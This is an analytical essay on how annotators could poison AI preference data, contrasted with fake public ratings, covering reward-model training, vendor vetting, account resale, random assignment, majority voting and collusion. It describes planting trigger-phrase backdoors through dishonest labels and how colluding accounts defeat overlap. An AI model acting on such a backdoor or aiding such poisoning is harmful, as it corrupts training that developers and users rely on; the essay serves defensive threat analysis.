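# How Poisoning AI Preference Annotation Differs from Manipulating Public Ratings

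## How public ratings and preference labels are collected and used

Preference annotation is paid work in which people, called annotators, judge the outputs of an AI model, and the model's developer trains it on their judgments. An annotator can poison the data by judging dishonestly to change what the model learns. People often compare this with rating manipulation, the much older practice of posting or buying dishonest ratings to move a score or ranking that a shop, travel site or app store displays. Preference annotation and public ratings both combine many small human judgments into something that other people rely on, but they do so in quite different ways, and how far the comparison holds depends on those differences.

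### Public ratings

A public rating is a score, review or vote that anyone with an account can post. For example, a user might give a hotel or phone charger a number of stars and add a few lines of text. The site then displays the new average, and may also use it to sort listings. Both the average and the sorting influence some buyers' choices.

A hotel with 50 ratings and an average of 4.2 has collected 210 stars. If a guest who hated the room gives it one star, the total becomes 211 stars over 51 ratings, an average of about 4.14, and a site that rounds to one decimal place now shows 4.1. Some sites give extra weight to recent ratings or to those from confirmed purchases. Even so, the rating stays attached to one hotel and changes that hotel's score, which anyone, including the guest, can look up.

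### Preference labels

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, both usually written by an AI model, and picks the better one. This choice is recorded as a preference label. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026) describes the usual interface as a scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which didn't allow ties, and then trained only on which response was preferred. Both responses may be wrong, since the label records only that the annotator preferred one of them.

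Sometimes several annotators label the same item independently, which is called overlap. Developers then have to combine the answers, for instance by majority vote (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). They can also check the annotators' work by comparing it with "gold" answers from their own staff or by measuring the agreement rate, the share of overlapping items on which two annotators give the same label.

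Nobody displays a running total of the labels. The developer uses them to train a reward model, a separate AI model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r, as a prediction of how much people would like the response. The usual link between such numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

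Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter, and the reward model currently gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that an annotator would pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Only the difference between the scores affects this prediction, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, and two equal scores always give 0.5.

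Training compares this prediction with the label. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, as minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picked B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. A training step then adjusts the reward model to make the annotator's choice more probable. The push on the score difference is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other response, which is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 0.69 if the annotator picked B. In this example, a label that contradicts the reward model therefore pushes more than twice as hard as one that confirms it, whether the annotator was perceptive, careless or malicious.

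If ten annotators labelled this same pair and seven chose A, the loss on those ten labels would be smallest at a score difference of ln(7/3), about 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of exactly 0.7. In that special case, the reward model turns a tally into a score, much as the hotel site does. But developers train reward models to score responses that no annotator has read, and a reward model can do this because it is a single neural network that uses the same parameters for every prompt.

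The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, though many writers use the name for the whole process, including the labelling. The developer's main model writes responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the notation of Sanderson and colleagues, the algorithm maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those it produced before this stage. A larger β penalises drift more heavily. Developers need this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising too hard for its scores produces high scores and poor text. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts with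 compared responses for the reward model and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does not use a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with β times the change in a response's log-probability under the main model since the stage began. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of response A by 3 and lowered that of response B by 5, the gap of 8 is multiplied by 0.1 to give 0.8, and the formula returns the same 0.69 as before. Each label therefore affects the main model directly under DPO, rather than through a reward model as in RLHF.

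### Annotation in 2026

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked instruction guides and Slack channels to describe how hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT chats for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt (sometimes a whole conversation), summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several ChatGPT responses. The dashboard leaves out the username but sometimes shows a summary of the person's past use of the chatbot. The contractors' aims include reducing flattery and the number of responses in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. A developer can easily turn such ratings into preference labels by pairing the highest-rated response with a lower-rated one, as the makers of the research dataset UltraFeedback did.

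In a second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox cited an internal document saying that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom only review others' work.

Most developers buy preference data through intermediaries. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which the vendor delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides agree on what makes a good label, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. The responses being compared should come from the current family of models, because labels on another model's writing are less useful. The data may therefore be out of date if the developer isn't ready to use it when it arrives. Lambert also calls obtaining this data one of the most opaque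 parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

Besides comparing responses, annotators now do a good deal of paid writing. For *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers, many of them at Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, then the ideal response to each prompt (a "golden output"), then a detailed checklist of what made the response ideal (a "rubric"). Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Other workers write down every step that led to the golden output, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, or look for prompts on which the client's model fails. Workers seldom know who the client is. *Some AI Gig Workers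 Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) compares the contractors' work to designing the bar exam.

Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which comes to roughly $130 each. The work can stop without notice. A screenwriter whose account appeared in Longreads (2026) was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

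Rubrics became valuable because developers wanted an equivalent of the automatic tests that had worked in programming. According to Dzieza, chatbots trained on people's grades had become very good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable to be useful. Code was the exception, since a computer can run a program to check whether it works. Developers built on this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the key. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) credit reinforcement learning after the initial training with impressive gains in reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also find that its success depends on whether the model already produces the desired behaviour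 with enough probability, which may be one reason developers still pay for human-written examples. Legal memos and advertising copy have no such automatic test, so developers try to create one by writing a rubric.

Published recipes give some idea of how far the change has gone. The developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, trained it on about a million preference pairs and then did a small run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. For R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek began large-scale reinforcement learning with checkable problems and used preference-based reward models only in the last stage, to polish the result. In some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and merge their skills into one model at the end. AI models also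 supply some of the comparisons that people used to make, and the mix of human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

Checkable rewards have replaced preference labels mainly in mathematics, code and other tasks with a definite right answer. Labels still matter for tone, style, helpfulness and much of what a model should refuse. People also still write the tests, answer keys and rubrics that checkable rewards depend on. A dishonest rubric introduces a dishonest human judgment into a model's training, although it is not strictly a poisoned label.

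### The argument from precedent

Fake reviews enter discussions of annotation as the premise of an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Rating sites combine the judgments of many strangers, and can check few of those judgments against any fact.
2. People corrupted rating sites on a wide scale, to the point that fake reviews have a market of their own.
3. Preference annotation also combines the judgments of many strangers, and developers can check few of those judgments against any fact.
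4. Therefore people will corrupt preference annotation on a wide scale.

The description of annotation in the third line is fair, at least for the part of training that still uses preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues similarly write that preference data often comes from third parties and that developers cannot always verify its integrity. Gold answers and reviewers give developers more of a check than a hotel site has, but a gold answer about which cover letter reads better is still somebody's opinion.

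The conclusion follows from the three lines above it only if ratings were successfully manipulated *because* they pool the judgments of strangers, a premise that people who use the comparison rarely state. If that is the cause, annotation shares it and the precedent applies. But rating sites have other features that could explain the manipulation, such as free accounts, a public score and sellers with money at stake. A system that pools strangers' judgments without those features might have been much harder to manipulate.

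Researchers also had reasons to worry about annotators that did not depend on the comparison with public ratings. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) listed the possibility that individual human evaluators poison the data. RLHF at scale needs many evaluators, so some of them may be compromised, and some projects had let evaluators talk to the model about anything they liked. A malicious evaluator could then plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appeared. Casper and colleagues classed this as a problem that developers could address within RLHF, and said it was unclear how feasible such attacks were. Later that year, *RLHFPoison* (2023) raised a similar concern about annotators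 who deliberately rank responses misleadingly, and tested it by flipping selected labels to make a model write longer responses.

One anonymous contractor who had worked on training for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, as sabotage, and at other times chose at random. The contractor acted out of guilt about the work, apparently without being paid to do so, and was unsure whether it made much difference when hundreds of other people were also rating. This single account establishes that some poisoned labels get made. It is not evidence that those labels change a model, and still less that anyone has organised the practice the way sellers and brokers organised fake reviews.

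Whether the precedent holds therefore depends on how the two systems work, and they differ in several ways. An attacker needs an account to submit false ratings but a job as an annotator to submit poisoned labels. Raters go straight to the product they want to rate, whereas annotators choose or receive tasks from a queue that someone else has filled. Raters can see how a false entry changes the displayed average, while annotators' labels go into a training run at a company whose name they may not know. Sellers gain from false ratings of their own and their rivals' goods, but poisoned labels would have to benefit someone else. A rating affects one product's score, whereas a label helps set the parameters behind every response a model gives. The number of false entries an attacker needs may also differ. A site that finds a false rating can delete it and recalculate the average, but deleting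 a poisoned label doesn't change a model already trained on it.

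## Identity checks, contracts and the sale of accounts

Opening an account on a rating site usually takes a few minutes and an email address or phone number. Few sites ask for a passport, so the number of accounts one person can hold depends mostly on how many addresses and numbers they can get and how quickly the site detects the accounts. Accounts are also for sale. *SecuritySnack*, a report on account sellers by the security firm DomainTools, lists one shop that advertised "verified" accounts on 11 platforms, including Gmail, Facebook and Reddit, for $2.10 to $40 each. The shop doesn't sell the accounts specifically for reviewing, but anyone with a Google account can post a review on Google Maps.

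At those prices, an attacker could buy four accounts for between $8.40 and $160. A one-star rating from each would lower the average of the hotel with 50 ratings from 4.2 to 3.96. If the site accepted ratings only from confirmed guests, the attacker would also have to pay for four stays, which would probably cost far more than the accounts.

### What annotators hand over

An annotator has to give a vendor much more information than a reviewer gives a hotel site. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the sign-up at Outlier, an annotation platform that belongs to the data company Scale AI. Workers enter a name, address and phone number, confirm the phone number, supply identity and tax information, and set up a way to be paid, usually PayPal. Outlier then marks the account as ready for work. DeleteMe, a company that removes people's personal data from websites, says Outlier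 also collects bank details, IP addresses and information about the worker's device and browser. Outlier needs some of this information to pay people. A hotel site doesn't pay its reviewers, so it has less reason to ask for it.

Mercor asks for even more. Dzieza describes how it hired a former journalist, identified by the pseudonym Katya. An AI named Melvin interviewed her on camera and asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. Another Mercor worker said the software, called Insightful, tracked everything he did on his computer and timed his work to the second. Workers who discover who the client is may not tell anyone, including their colleagues. Many vendors also run automated skill assessments. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, a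 ratio Dzieza says is not unusual.

One person could therefore open several rating accounts in an afternoon but might wait weeks for a single annotation job. Once hired, though, an attacker can submit a hundred poisoned labels through that one job, and the vendor pays for the time spent on them. Posting a hundred false ratings of one hotel takes a hundred accounts, because rating sites generally allow one rating per account for each product. Vetting makes the first poisoned label much harder to submit but adds almost no difficulty to the next ninety-nine.

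Vendors usually do this vetting, and a large developer may have many vendors. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, linked Amazon to 18 data firms, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. An attacker needs to get past only one vendor's checks. Workers also routinely move between vendors. The ones Dzieza interviewed sign up with Handshake, Micro1, Alignerr and others while they wait for Mercor to send more work, so an annotator whom one vendor dismisses for dishonesty may go on to work for a competitor.

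### Who does the work

Vendors check annotators' identities, so in principle they can hold malicious annotators to account in a way that isn't possible with anonymous reviewers. This deters an attacker only if the person who passed the checks is the one who does the labelling, the vendor can establish that a label was dishonest, and the attacker would lose more from being dismissed than they would gain from the attack.

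There is considerable evidence against the first of these premises. Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, used false names to join Facebook and WhatsApp groups where members trade accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. They trade them because Outlier pays the customary rate in the account holder's country, which makes an American or European account worth much more than a Kenyan or Indian one. Some sellers offer whole accounts. Some owners instead keep the account and split the pay with a worker in a poorer country (a "tasker") who does the labelling.

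The reporters paid a seller $70 and then another $30 for a European account, but the seller asked for $50 more and they received nothing. They also posed as a Romanian account owner offering a tasker 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya replied, as did a man in India who wanted to sell an Indian account for $25. One of the Kenyans said he had worked on a Canadian account the week before and that its owner gave him half. Another sent images from an Italian account. A third, who said he managed a team of taskers, complained that he didn't know why Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud.

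The reporters never took control of a working account, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. The taskers' reports of sharing pay are more persuasive because several people described the same arrangement and some sent supporting images. If the manager was telling the truth about his 40 accounts, one person had held dozens of vetted identities, and Outlier had detected them. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

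AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, that the company also uses behavioural signals and fraud detection, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake annotation accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The number of groups is a poor measure of how many accounts are transferred, especially since some sellers deliver nothing. The large annotation companies told Business Insider that they ban resale and have safeguards against it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been fighting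 fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years, and had barred users in some countries from certain projects to reduce cheating.

Ride-hailing companies have had the same trouble, although they check their workers at least as carefully. Fortune (2025) reported on a black market in ride-share and delivery accounts, even though most drivers need a valid licence or other identification, insurance and a background check. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2025) examined 80 Facebook groups in that market and found that Facebook had removed nine of them by April 1, 2025. Uber said it has safeguards to verify that the person using an account is its owner, and that it bans account holders it catches sharing. Passengers can also compare the driver with the photograph in the app, but nobody meets an annotator, so a vendor has to keep checking identity after sign-up to know who is doing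 the work.

The motive in the account trade is wages. None of the conversations that AlgorithmWatch published is about what a model might learn from the work. A tasker who wants to keep earning also has good reason to label well, since one of the Kenyans said that accounts often get suspended for poor-quality work. The trade is weak evidence that anyone is poisoning labels, but it shows that the name on an account can belong to someone who has never seen the tasks. A buyer who wanted to poison labels could use the same market.

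Better-organised impostors may have worked at Mercor. Several sources told Forbes that employees suspected that North Korean operatives had worked for the company under other people's identities (*Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration*, 2026). Forbes did not report that the suspected operatives tampered with data. North Koreans have certainly obtained other remote jobs. According to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike had investigated more than 320 cases in which operatives were hired as remote software developers, a job for which most applicants have to speak to a person. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts uncover another massive North Korean fake IT worker scam network*, reported that the security firm Nisos had uncovered another large operation, apparently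 also run by North Koreans. People who can get remote developer jobs on that scale could presumably place several annotators on one project if they had a reason to.

Impostors also need identity details, and vendors store many of them. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. If that data included documents collected for identity checks, impostors could use them to pass such checks.

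Someone inside the vendor can also bypass the vetting. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that the manager of its Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. A former employee quoted in Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* said that the project needed computer scientists with doctoral-level expertise, and that the father was the only one the manager knew and did most of the work. Mercor's spokesperson told Forbes that the company had recovered the money and that customers had lost nothing. She told Gazetteer SF that the founders hadn't known that the manager often paid contractors through the payment app Venmo and recorded the payments as special bonuses, though the former employee called the practice an open secret. Nobody has accused the father of labelling dishonestly. But Mercor discovered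 the scheme because it had paid contractors more than it billed Anthropic, and a relative who accepted ordinary pay would not have created that discrepancy.

### What a vendor can prove

A preference label doesn't record the annotator's reason. When two cover letters are about equally good, honest annotators will disagree, and anyone who picks the weaker one can say it read better. Statistical checks over many labels can pick out an unusual annotator, but they can't show whether the cause is malice, carelessness or odd taste. A vendor looking at the labels of the self-described saboteur Cox interviewed would have had trouble telling the deliberate choices from the random ones.

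Vendors don't need proof to deter poisoning, because their contracts promise workers so little that they can dismiss people on suspicion alone. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that the company's project work can pause or end at any time. Workers on Surge AI's platform sometimes learn that they have lost their jobs only when they log in and find no tasks, an experience they call "the dash of death". One man who had been training voice models found that the support button had stopped working too.

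Cox's reporting from September 2026 shows how vendors use that freedom. OpenAI's contractors may not use AI to do their work, and the contractors who review them are supposed to catch those who do. According to an internal document, reviewers should judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, and AI detection tools are unreliable and should not be used. Reviewers also may not tell suspects what raised the suspicion. They look for signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast work. One contractor said that vendors had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

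Vendors therefore do enforce their contracts, including a rule that they often can't prove someone has broken. But a reviewer can at least read pasted AI text, whereas a choice between response A and response B leaves very little to examine beyond the choice itself and the time it took. An annotator who read both responses carefully and deliberately picked the worse one would take a normal amount of time and look like a conscientious worker with poor judgment. Written critiques and rubrics give the vendor more to examine because the annotator has to justify the judgment in words, and it may be harder to justify a dishonest choice than to make one.

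Monitoring software can show that a worker was active, and perhaps that they had a chatbot open, but it can't record why they preferred a response. Two of the people Dzieza interviewed said they sometimes turned it off, in one case to work unpaid and stay under the time limit for a task.

An older case suggests that vendors have missed much cruder problems, even gibberish, which is about the easiest kind of bad data to recognise. Futurism, drawing on internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained, describes a Scale AI project for Google in 2023 and 2024 that supposed experts flooded with gibberish, false information and AI-generated text. According to former contractors, many of the people responsible still got paid because Scale could hardly catch them all, and some of those it did catch came back. Vendors have had two years to improve since then, and the reviewers Cox describes may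 be part of that improvement.

### What dismissal costs

Losing the work would be serious for many annotators. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, some of whom rate search results for Google. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Of those surveyed, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Some people earn far more. One playwright told Dzieza that the work brought in $10,000 a month.

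Suppose an attack is worth G to an attacker who has a probability p of being caught and would lose L if dismissed. The threat of dismissal deters someone who cares only about money if p × L is greater than G. If L is a year of the median pay and p is one in ten (a figure chosen only for illustration), any attack worth more than $2,262 would be profitable. A tasker who receives 40% of the same earnings has about $9,050 to lose, so the threshold falls to $905. For someone who can replace a blocked account for $70, the threshold is $7.

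The last of these figures applies only if the buyer receives the account, which AlgorithmWatch's reporters did not. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes workers who keep several accounts in case they are caught breaking rules and suspended. The manager with 40 blocked accounts had none left when he spoke to the reporters, but he was still in the business and asked whether they had any work for his team.

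If the vendor dismissed the annotator and then sued for breach of contract, it would have the name and address of the account's owner. The owner might be a student in Toronto who had rented out the login and never seen the labels in question. The attacker would then be someone else, quite possibly in another country.

The reply about accountability is thus strongest for annotators who work under their own names and depend on the income, probably most of them. It is much weaker for people on borrowed accounts, who are in nearly the same position as the owner of a bought rating account, except that they pay more and the seller is more likely to cheat them. Accountability also does little to deter annotators who are already leaving the job or don't care about the money.

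### The access that attack research assumes

Most studies of poisoned labels assume that the attacker has already got past such checks and can submit labels. *RLHFPoison*, for instance, simulated its malicious annotators. Such experiments measure what an attacker could do with access, but not how likely anyone is to get it.

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) study attacks that poison text-to-image models through preference data comparing pairs of images. They consider two kinds of attacker. The more powerful one inserts complete records into the training data, choosing the prompt, both images and the label, whereas an ordinary annotator only judges what appears on the screen. The other supplies prompts and image pairs for honest annotators to label, but needs to know which reward model the developer uses. Such preference data comes from large crowds of workers,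 and the paper is unusually frank in calling an attacker's access to that workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". The reported success rates of up to 96.88% all depend on that premise.

They also assume that the developer collects its preference dataset from public sources on the internet. In that case there might be no interview or identity check, and access would be about as easy as on a rating site. Developers who buy from vendors are better protected, but how much depends heavily on the project's size. If 10,000 contractors, roughly the number on OpenAI's largest projects, each supplied the same number of labels, an attacker would need 100 accounts to control 1% of the labels. These would cost $7,000 at $70 each, assuming that every seller delivered and all the accounts ended up on the same project. The manager's 40 accounts would have given him 0.4%.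 On a project with 200 annotators, an attacker would need only two accounts to control 1%. However, small projects often want specialists, such as organic chemists, whose accounts are presumably harder to find for sale in a WhatsApp group.

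## Who decides which items an attacker can label

Someone who wants to lower a particular hotel's rating can go straight to that hotel's page. An annotator who wants to change how a model answers questions about a particular subject must first receive prompts on that subject, and software often decides who gets which item. This makes annotation safer than public ratings against attackers with a narrow target. The protection is much weaker when annotators write their own prompts or when the attacker's goal isn't tied to a particular subject.

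### Random assignment

Suppose a project has 100,000 items, each a prompt with two responses, and collects one preference label for each. Attackers supply 1,000 of the labels, or 1%. They care only about one medicine, which comes up in 100 items. If the software assigns items at random, the attackers can expect to label one of those 100. They have a 37% chance of getting none and about an 8% chance of getting three or more. If they could choose their items, they could label all 100 and have 900 labels left over.

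When items are assigned at random, attackers label about the same share of any one topic as they do of the whole project. To label half the items about the medicine, they would have to label about half of all items, or 50,000. If they could choose which items to label, they would need to label only 50.

Rating sites offer no such protection. The four bought ratings lowered the hotel's average from 4.2 to 3.96 because they all went to the same hotel. If they had been assigned at random among a thousand similar hotels, they would almost certainly have gone to four different ones and lowered each average by about 0.06. Public leaderboards that pair AI models at random before each vote also rely on random assignment to spread out an attacker's votes.

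Many projects probably fall between random assignment and free choice. The OpenAI contractors in Cox's reporting pick tasks from a dashboard, and their degree of choice depends on how many tasks they can see and how much they can tell about each one. Being allowed to skip items also gives annotators some choice. If the attackers in the example could skip nine items for every one they labelled, they would look at 10,000 items to submit their 1,000 labels, and would find about ten on the medicine instead of one.

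### Overlap

A developer can also have three annotators label each item and keep the majority's answer. Suppose that a share f of the annotators are malicious and all want the same answer, and that the honest annotators all prefer the other one. The attackers capture the label if at least two of the three annotators are malicious. The chance of exactly two is 3f²(1 − f), since any of the three could be the honest one, and the chance of three is f³. So:

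P(capture) = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

If three annotators label each item and the majority decides, malicious annotators who make up 2% of the pool capture about 0.12% of labels, compared with 2% when each item has a single annotator. At 5%, they capture about 0.7%. The benefit shrinks as attackers become more common. At 20% they capture 10.4%, and at 50% the vote makes no difference. In the medicine example, with 1% of annotators malicious, the attackers would have about a 3% chance of capturing any of the 100 target items. The developer has to collect three times as many labels to get this protection.

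The formula is too optimistic wherever honest annotators disagree, which is often. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators from existing data flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators were presumably not attackers, but if removing a few careless people can change the majority's verdict, adding a few attackers could too.

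Suppose annotators are comparing two cover letters, A and B, and 70% of honest annotators would pick A while the attackers want B. A majority of three honest annotators would choose B 21.6% of the time. If one of the three is an attacker, B wins unless both of the others pick A, so a single attacker raises B's chance to 51%.

For pairs this close, majority voting can increase the attackers' influence. If 2% of annotators are malicious, the chance that B wins the vote rises by 1.8 percentage points, from 21.6% to 23.4%. With one annotator per item, it would rise by only 1.4 points, from 30% to 31.4%. As long as attackers are few, majority voting increases their influence whenever between about 21% and 79% of honest annotators favour the attackers' answer. Overlap therefore protects clear-cut judgments, such as whether a response helps someone commit a violent crime, far better than it protects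 matters of taste.

### Collusion

The formula also assumes independence. It multiplies f by itself, which is correct only if finding one malicious annotator on an item makes a second no more likely. The attackers' shared goal doesn't violate this assumption, because the formula already assumes they all vote the same way. The assumption fails if they can arrange to label the same items.

In the extreme case, attackers always label items in pairs. The average item receives 3f malicious labels, so the pairs would capture 3f/2 of the items. At f = 2% that is 3%, about 25 times the formula's result and more than the 2% they would capture with one annotator per item, though they would have to submit three times as many labels to keep the same share. Attackers could pair up by choosing the same tasks from a dashboard, or a vendor could accidentally pair them by sending whole batches of work to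 the same small team.

Someone with one account can't capture a clear-cut item, because the other two annotators will outvote them, but someone with two accounts can. The protection that overlap provides therefore depends on the identity checks. One man told AlgorithmWatch he had run 40 accounts, which would count as 40 independent opinions unless the vendor knew they were linked.

### What peer review has already worked out

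Academic conferences have faced the same problem for years and have studied it in much more detail. Large AI conferences now receive tens of thousands of papers, and software assigns a few reviewers to each. The software compares the paper's text with reviewers' past work and considers their "bids", which are requests to review particular papers. A dishonest reviewer can bid for a friend's paper to praise it, or for a rival's to get it rejected. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) acknowledges that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years.

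Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, measured how much bidding lets a reviewer control which paper they are assigned. Using data reconstructed from a 2018 conference with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, they simulated a reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under the usual assignment method, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding and always got it with these bids. Even the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

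Their remedy is to cap the probability of assigning any reviewer to any particular paper. An optimiser first finds the probabilities that give the best expected match within the cap. The software then draws one assignment at random, so that each pairing occurs with the probability the optimiser chose. With a cap of 50%, the conference kept 90.8% of the match quality, and no bid could raise a reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper above 50%. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports that several editions of the AAAI conference have used the method and that it is built into the widely used OpenReview system.

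A 50% chance is still high compared with the 1% in the medicine example. Conferences can't go nearly that low, because a paper needs reviewers who understand it. A small pool also limits how low the cap can be. One of the datasets had 24 reviewers, and with three per paper, the average reviewer had a 12.5% chance of getting any given paper, so a cap of 10% was impossible. An annotation project that collects three labels per item from 24 organic chemists would have the same limit. A project that compares everyday chatbot answers can draw on thousands of more or less interchangeable people, so it could assign items almost uniformly with little loss of label quality.

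Jecmen and colleagues also considered reviewers who work together, since two dishonest reviewers out of three can overrule the honest one. They proved that finding the best assignment under arbitrary restrictions on pairs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The problem becomes manageable if the organisers sort reviewers into separate groups, such as universities, and never assign two people from one group to the same paper. With randomly drawn groups of 15, this rule did not reduce assignment quality any further than the 50% cap already had. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, have since computed assignments for more than 20,000 papers and 20,000 reviewers in under 20 minutes, using a method that penalises putting past co-authors on the same paper.

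Annotation vendors could use much the same method. They have no list of co-authors, but those that collect payment and device details could stop accounts that share these details from labelling the same item. This would partly restore the independence that the capture formula depends on, even when the vendor isn't sure enough that accounts are linked to ban anyone.

A large pool gives less protection when its members can choose their items. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an author with m allies in a pool of A people, where each paper gets R reviewers. Under random assignment, the chance that at least one ally reviews the paper is at most Rm/(A − 1), which falls as the pool grows. For a ring of 20 (the author and 19 allies) in a pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, that is 4 × 19/9,999, or 0.76%. If the software instead grants each ally's bid with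 probability π, the chance is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, which doesn't depend on the size of the pool. In the paper's simulations, the ring got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment, and 71.0% when the software granted 30% of the allies' bids. By the same logic, Mercor's 30,000 contractors would dilute a small group of attackers only on projects where annotators can't ask for particular items.

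Random assignment may also make it harder for colluders to trust each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes reviewers who recruit strangers on WhatsApp, Telegram and X to bid for one another's papers. In the paper's simulation, randomisation lowered the success rate of the strongest bidding strategy from 67.3% to 31.1%, while keeping 96.8% of match quality for honest reviewers. Colluders could no longer tell whether a partner had failed to place the promised bid or had placed it and lost, so they could not enforce the deal. An attacker who hired strangers to poison labels on one topic would have similar trouble checking their work, unlike an attacker who ran all the accounts alone.

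These results come from simulations. Jecmen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure the effect at a real conference without knowing which reviewers were cheating. The case for prevention is stronger because detection has done poorly. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) reports that, in one dataset, colluders could get assigned to up to 30% of each other's papers without being detected. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022), written by conference organisers, likewise concludes that preventing malicious behaviour during matching is better than looking for it afterwards.

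But removing bids isn't enough to make assignment random. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) showed that colluders can exploit the text matching as well. A vendor that routes items by the expertise annotators claim likewise gives them some influence over what they see.

### When annotators write the prompts

All of this assumes that someone other than the annotator wrote the prompt. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that in the preference dataset Anthropic published in 2022, the annotator who chose each prompt also ranked the two responses. Researchers still use this dataset in poisoning experiments.

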